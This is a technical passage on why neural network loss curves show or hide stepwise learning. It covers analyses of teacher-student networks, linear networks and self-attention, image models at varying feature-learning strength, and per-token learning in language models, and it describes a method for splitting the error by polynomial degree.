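For weights p^(−β) with β > ½, learning neuron p takes time proportional to p^β, and the neurons after it contribute about p^(1−2β) to the loss, so the loss at time t is proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β). The exponent is −0.75 for β = 0.8 and −1.5 for β = 2. A student with m neurons can learn only about m directions, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss levels off at about m^(1−2β). Ren and colleagues proved these rates for online SGD, with a time unit that grows like d^(k/2−1). With a step size chosen to suit the number of examples n, the loss falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)).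 This exponent is half as large because weaker directions also need smaller steps.

For He₄, the network first learns the direction with the largest product of weight and starting overlap S₀, so the order can differ from the order of the weights. It learns a direction with weight 0.5 and S₀ = 0.004 at time 63, before one with weight 1 and S₀ = 0.0015 at time 83.

In simulations with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 target neurons and β = 0.8, the loss curves became smooth towards the end and then flattened at a level set by the student's width. With the best width for each compute budget (width times steps), the theory predicts a loss proportional to the budget to the power −⅓. The measured slope was slightly steeper. The theorem requires the number of target neurons to grow no faster than a small power of the input dimension d, and its condition on the information exponent excludes both ReLU and |z|.

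The case σ = He₂ needs a different proof, because the student neurons no longer move independently. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with quadratic activation finds direction j, which has weight λⱼ = j^(−α), at a time proportional to 1/λⱼ. For α above ½, the loss again falls as t^(−(2α−1)/α). If all the weights are equal, the formula gives a single drop. Each step is also less abrupt than for He₄. For one neuron and 3,200 inputs, the squared overlap grows along a logistic curve from 1/3,200, and it takes about three quarters as long to rise from 10% to 90% as it does to reach 10%. In the paper's simulation with 2,400 directions and α = 1, the loss followed a smooth power law.

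### When the singular values fill an interval

The training curves of linear networks can lose their steps in the same way. A two-layer linear network with whitened inputs learns the mode with singular value σ at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2σ), where ρ sets the squared size of the starting weights. Martin and colleagues measure time as s = t/ln(1/ρ). As ρ goes to zero, the network at time s has learned exactly the modes with singular values above 1/(2s), and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

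With a fixed number of modes, the limiting loss curve is a staircase. If the number of modes grows in proportion to the input dimension d, the steps become smaller and more numerous. In the simulations, the hidden layer is 0.55 times as wide as the input, so the limiting curve has about 13 steps for 24 inputs and about 53 for 96. As d grows, the singular values fill an interval, and the threshold 1/(2s) moves through it continuously, so only the first plateau remains. For singular values spread evenly between 1 and 2, the loss stays at its starting value until s = 0.25, then falls smoothly to 34% of that value at s = ⅓ and to zero at s = 0.5.

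The steps remain visible only if the starting weights are small enough. A mode with singular value σ takes ln(81)/(2σ) to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, and the next mode, with singular value σ − Δ, switches on about ln(1/ρ)·Δ/(2σ²) after the first. The steps therefore separate when ln(1/ρ) is above about 4.4σ/Δ. For σ = 1.5 and ten modes spaced 0.1 apart, ρ must be below about 10⁻²⁸. For a thousand modes spaced 0.001 apart, it must be below about 10^(−2,860), which is too small for a double-precision number to represent.

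A gap in the spectrum brings back a plateau. If the singular values all lie either between 1 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2, the loss is flat from s = 0.28 to s = 0.42. So whether high-dimensional linear networks show steps depends on both the number of singular values and how they cluster.

These results assume one layer that starts at zero and another with perpendicular columns of equal length. In the limit, the network has either fully learned a mode or not learned it at all, so it learns modes in as strict an order as a small network does. Martin and colleagues call the loss "a poor clock" for learning because it also doesn't reflect the early alignment of the singular directions.

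### Width, spectrum and starting weights

Zhang and colleagues tested what shortens or removes plateaus by comparing linear networks with linear self-attention, which omits the usual softmax and has an output that is quadratic in each head's key and query weights. In both cases, the data statistics had three relevant singular values in the proportions 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ).

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
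|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| All three singular values equal | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but still present |

In a linear network, the stages come from differences between singular values, and adding units doesn't change those differences. When the singular values are equal, all directions grow at the same rate, so the network learns them all in a single stage.

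In linear self-attention, the stages come from differences between the heads' starting weights, as for the quadratic units in the previous section, so equal singular values do not remove the plateaus. With more heads, the largest starting values are larger and closer together. In the simplified equation dv/dt = v² for each head, with Gaussian starting values of standard deviation 0.001, the two largest of 25 heads typically reach order 1 at times of about 510 and 660. With 100 heads, the times are about 400 and 470. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because the real heads interact.

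The plateaus get shorter as the random starting weights get larger. At intermediate sizes, the plateaus are faint, but the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random weights, stages generally don't appear, because the network starts far from any state where a narrower network could compute the same function.

The size of the initial weights alone doesn't determine whether a loss curve shows steps. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, without an initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and drops. When the starting rank was exactly the rank needed, the loss fell in one rapid exponential decay, although the network ended with the same kind of low-rank weights as after staged learning. An exponential loss curve therefore doesn't prove that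 a network is in the fixed-feature regime. Training also has no intermediate stage when one hidden unit can solve the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output.

### Image networks at different feature-learning strengths

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of feature learning on realistic image tasks. They subtracted each network's starting output from its current output and divided the result by a constant γ. A larger γ forces the weights to move further, which strengthens feature learning. They used online SGD to train fully connected networks with two to four layers, convolutional networks, 18-layer residual networks and vision transformers. They trained on a million generated handwritten digits, about six million CIFAR-like images, and randomly rotated and cropped images from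 TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

The experiments covered γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, with the learning rate tuned for each value. Networks with γ of about 0.01 or less behaved almost like fixed-feature models. When γ was far above 1, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. At very large γ, the loss often went through one or more further plateaus and drops in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. During the first plateau, the last layer's features aligned with the image labels.

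A model with a single weight w, which computes w^L/γ for a network of L layers, explains how many training steps these plateaus take. The output reaches a size of about 1 when w has grown to about γ^(1/L). While the output is small, w grows at a rate proportional to w^(L−1)/γ, so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to γ when L is at least three. The largest stable learning rate grows as γ^(2/L), so the number of steps on the plateau grows as γ^(1−2/L). For four layers, raising γ from 100 to 10,000 makes the plateau last ten times as many steps.

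Given enough training, networks with large γ were usually at least as accurate as those with γ = 1, but past some point increasing γ brought little gain. Practitioners therefore have little reason to train through a long plateau, which may be part of why steps are rare in ordinary training. The experiments show that realistic networks can produce staircases, but the alignment measure does not identify what a network learns at each step, so they are not evidence that networks learn the parts of a target in order of degree.

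A plateau followed by a drop also isn't always a passage between saddles. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) describes a network fitted to particle-scattering data. When a similar strength parameter is about 3 or more, the network's training curve shows one plateau and then a sudden drop. The network behaves like a linear model along the plateau, and the drop comes when its hidden units saturate and it stops being linear.

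### Single tokens under a smooth loss

A language model's loss averages over many different tokens, so it may hide steps in how individual tokens are learned. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set throughout training and fitted each token's loss curve with a sigmoid, a smooth step with a centre τ, a height and a width.

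The total loss followed a power law, but the loss on a single token typically stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training and levelled off. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by learning time τ and aligned the groups, the drops had similar shapes. The learning times followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer learned later. Combining one average drop shape with these learning times reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. The same held across more than 110 training runs that also varied the amount of data and the model size, up to 6 billion parameters.

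In repeated runs with different random seeds, the loss on each example token dropped at a similar time, so the timing depends more on the token than on chance. Wang and colleagues also ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that a 290-million-parameter model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and gave the top-ranked samples more weight during that period. The validation loss then fell 11% faster.

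This is the largest test so far of the idea behind Ren and colleagues' theorem. However, a sigmoid also fits a fairly gradual decline, and a good fit doesn't show that the weights passed near a saddle. The learning times matched common rules of thumb about token frequency and the length of dependencies in text, but these properties are only loosely related to polynomial degree.

A token can also depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by direction in weight space as well as by example. Between two checkpoints, the change in an example's loss along a direction is approximately the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved in it, plus a correction for curvature. The paper uses the directions in which the loss curves most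 strongly, and groups examples whose loss along a direction changes at similar times.

They first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the examples that required carrying a one. Even in the purest group, only 51% of examples involved a carry. With the split by direction, 97% of the examples in one group did, and 36% of the groups had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups with shared grammar, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

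These results come from small models. The method also drops directions along which the average loss rose, and then, for each remaining direction, drops the tokens whose loss rose along it. The second step removed nearly half the tokens per direction in the addition task and just over half in the English one. The remaining curves fall by construction, but their sudden, simultaneous drops are still informative.

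Training on a single task can make the steps visible again. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten basic algorithmic tasks. The validation loss barely improved over large ranges of compute, then dropped abruptly. They tested the models' internal representations and found useful features that had formed while the loss was flat. Disrupting a single learned feature could severely damage performance, which shows that the features contributed to it.

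### Splitting the loss into its parts

Very different kinds of learning can produce the same smooth total loss, so no analysis of the total curve can distinguish them. For example, a loss of exactly 1/(1 + t) could come from a single part that shrinks at this rate, in which case there is no order of learning. It could also be the sum of many parts that all shrink exponentially from the start at different rates λ, with sizes proportional to e^(−λ). These parts are learned in order but without sudden steps, as in the fixed-feature regime. Or it could be the sum of many parts that vanish suddenly in a strict sequence, where those that vanish near time τ have a combined size proportional to 1/(1 + τ)².

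Conversely, gradual changes in parts of a network can add up to a sharp change in its overall performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes controlled experiments in which this happened as many attention heads each gradually learned to continue repeated patterns.

To find the order, one has to measure the parts separately. For Gaussian inputs and a known target, this doesn't require knowing the hidden directions. Let r = f\* − f be the remaining error. Draw pairs of inputs x and x′ in which each coordinate of x′ has correlation c with the same coordinate of x, and average r(x)·r(x′) over many pairs. The result is

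R₀ + cR₁ + c²R₂ + c³R₃ + …,

where Rₖ is the average square of the degree-k part of the error, and the loss is half the sum of the Rₖ. Setting c = 0 gives the constant part, and c = −1 gives the even degrees minus the odd ones. Several values of c together give the lowest degrees, but high degrees are harder to separate.

In the opening section's worked example, a network that has learned degrees zero and one has a loss of 2/9. If the remaining error is purely quadratic, the average at c = 0.5 is ¼ · 4/9 ≈ 0.11. A purely linear error with the same loss would give an average of 0.22. Repeating this measurement during training would show whether a network learns by degree even when the loss has no plateaus.

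Splitting the error into parts reveals steps only if the split matches the learning order one is looking for. In Ren and colleagues' target with σ = He₄, every term has degree four, and so does the student's output, because its neurons use the same activation. The error therefore stays at degree four throughout training, and splitting it by degree cannot separate the terms. The sudden steps appear only when one measures the error along each direction vₚ, by averaging r(x)·He₄(vₚ·x). This average starts at aₚ and drops to about zero when the network learns neuron p.
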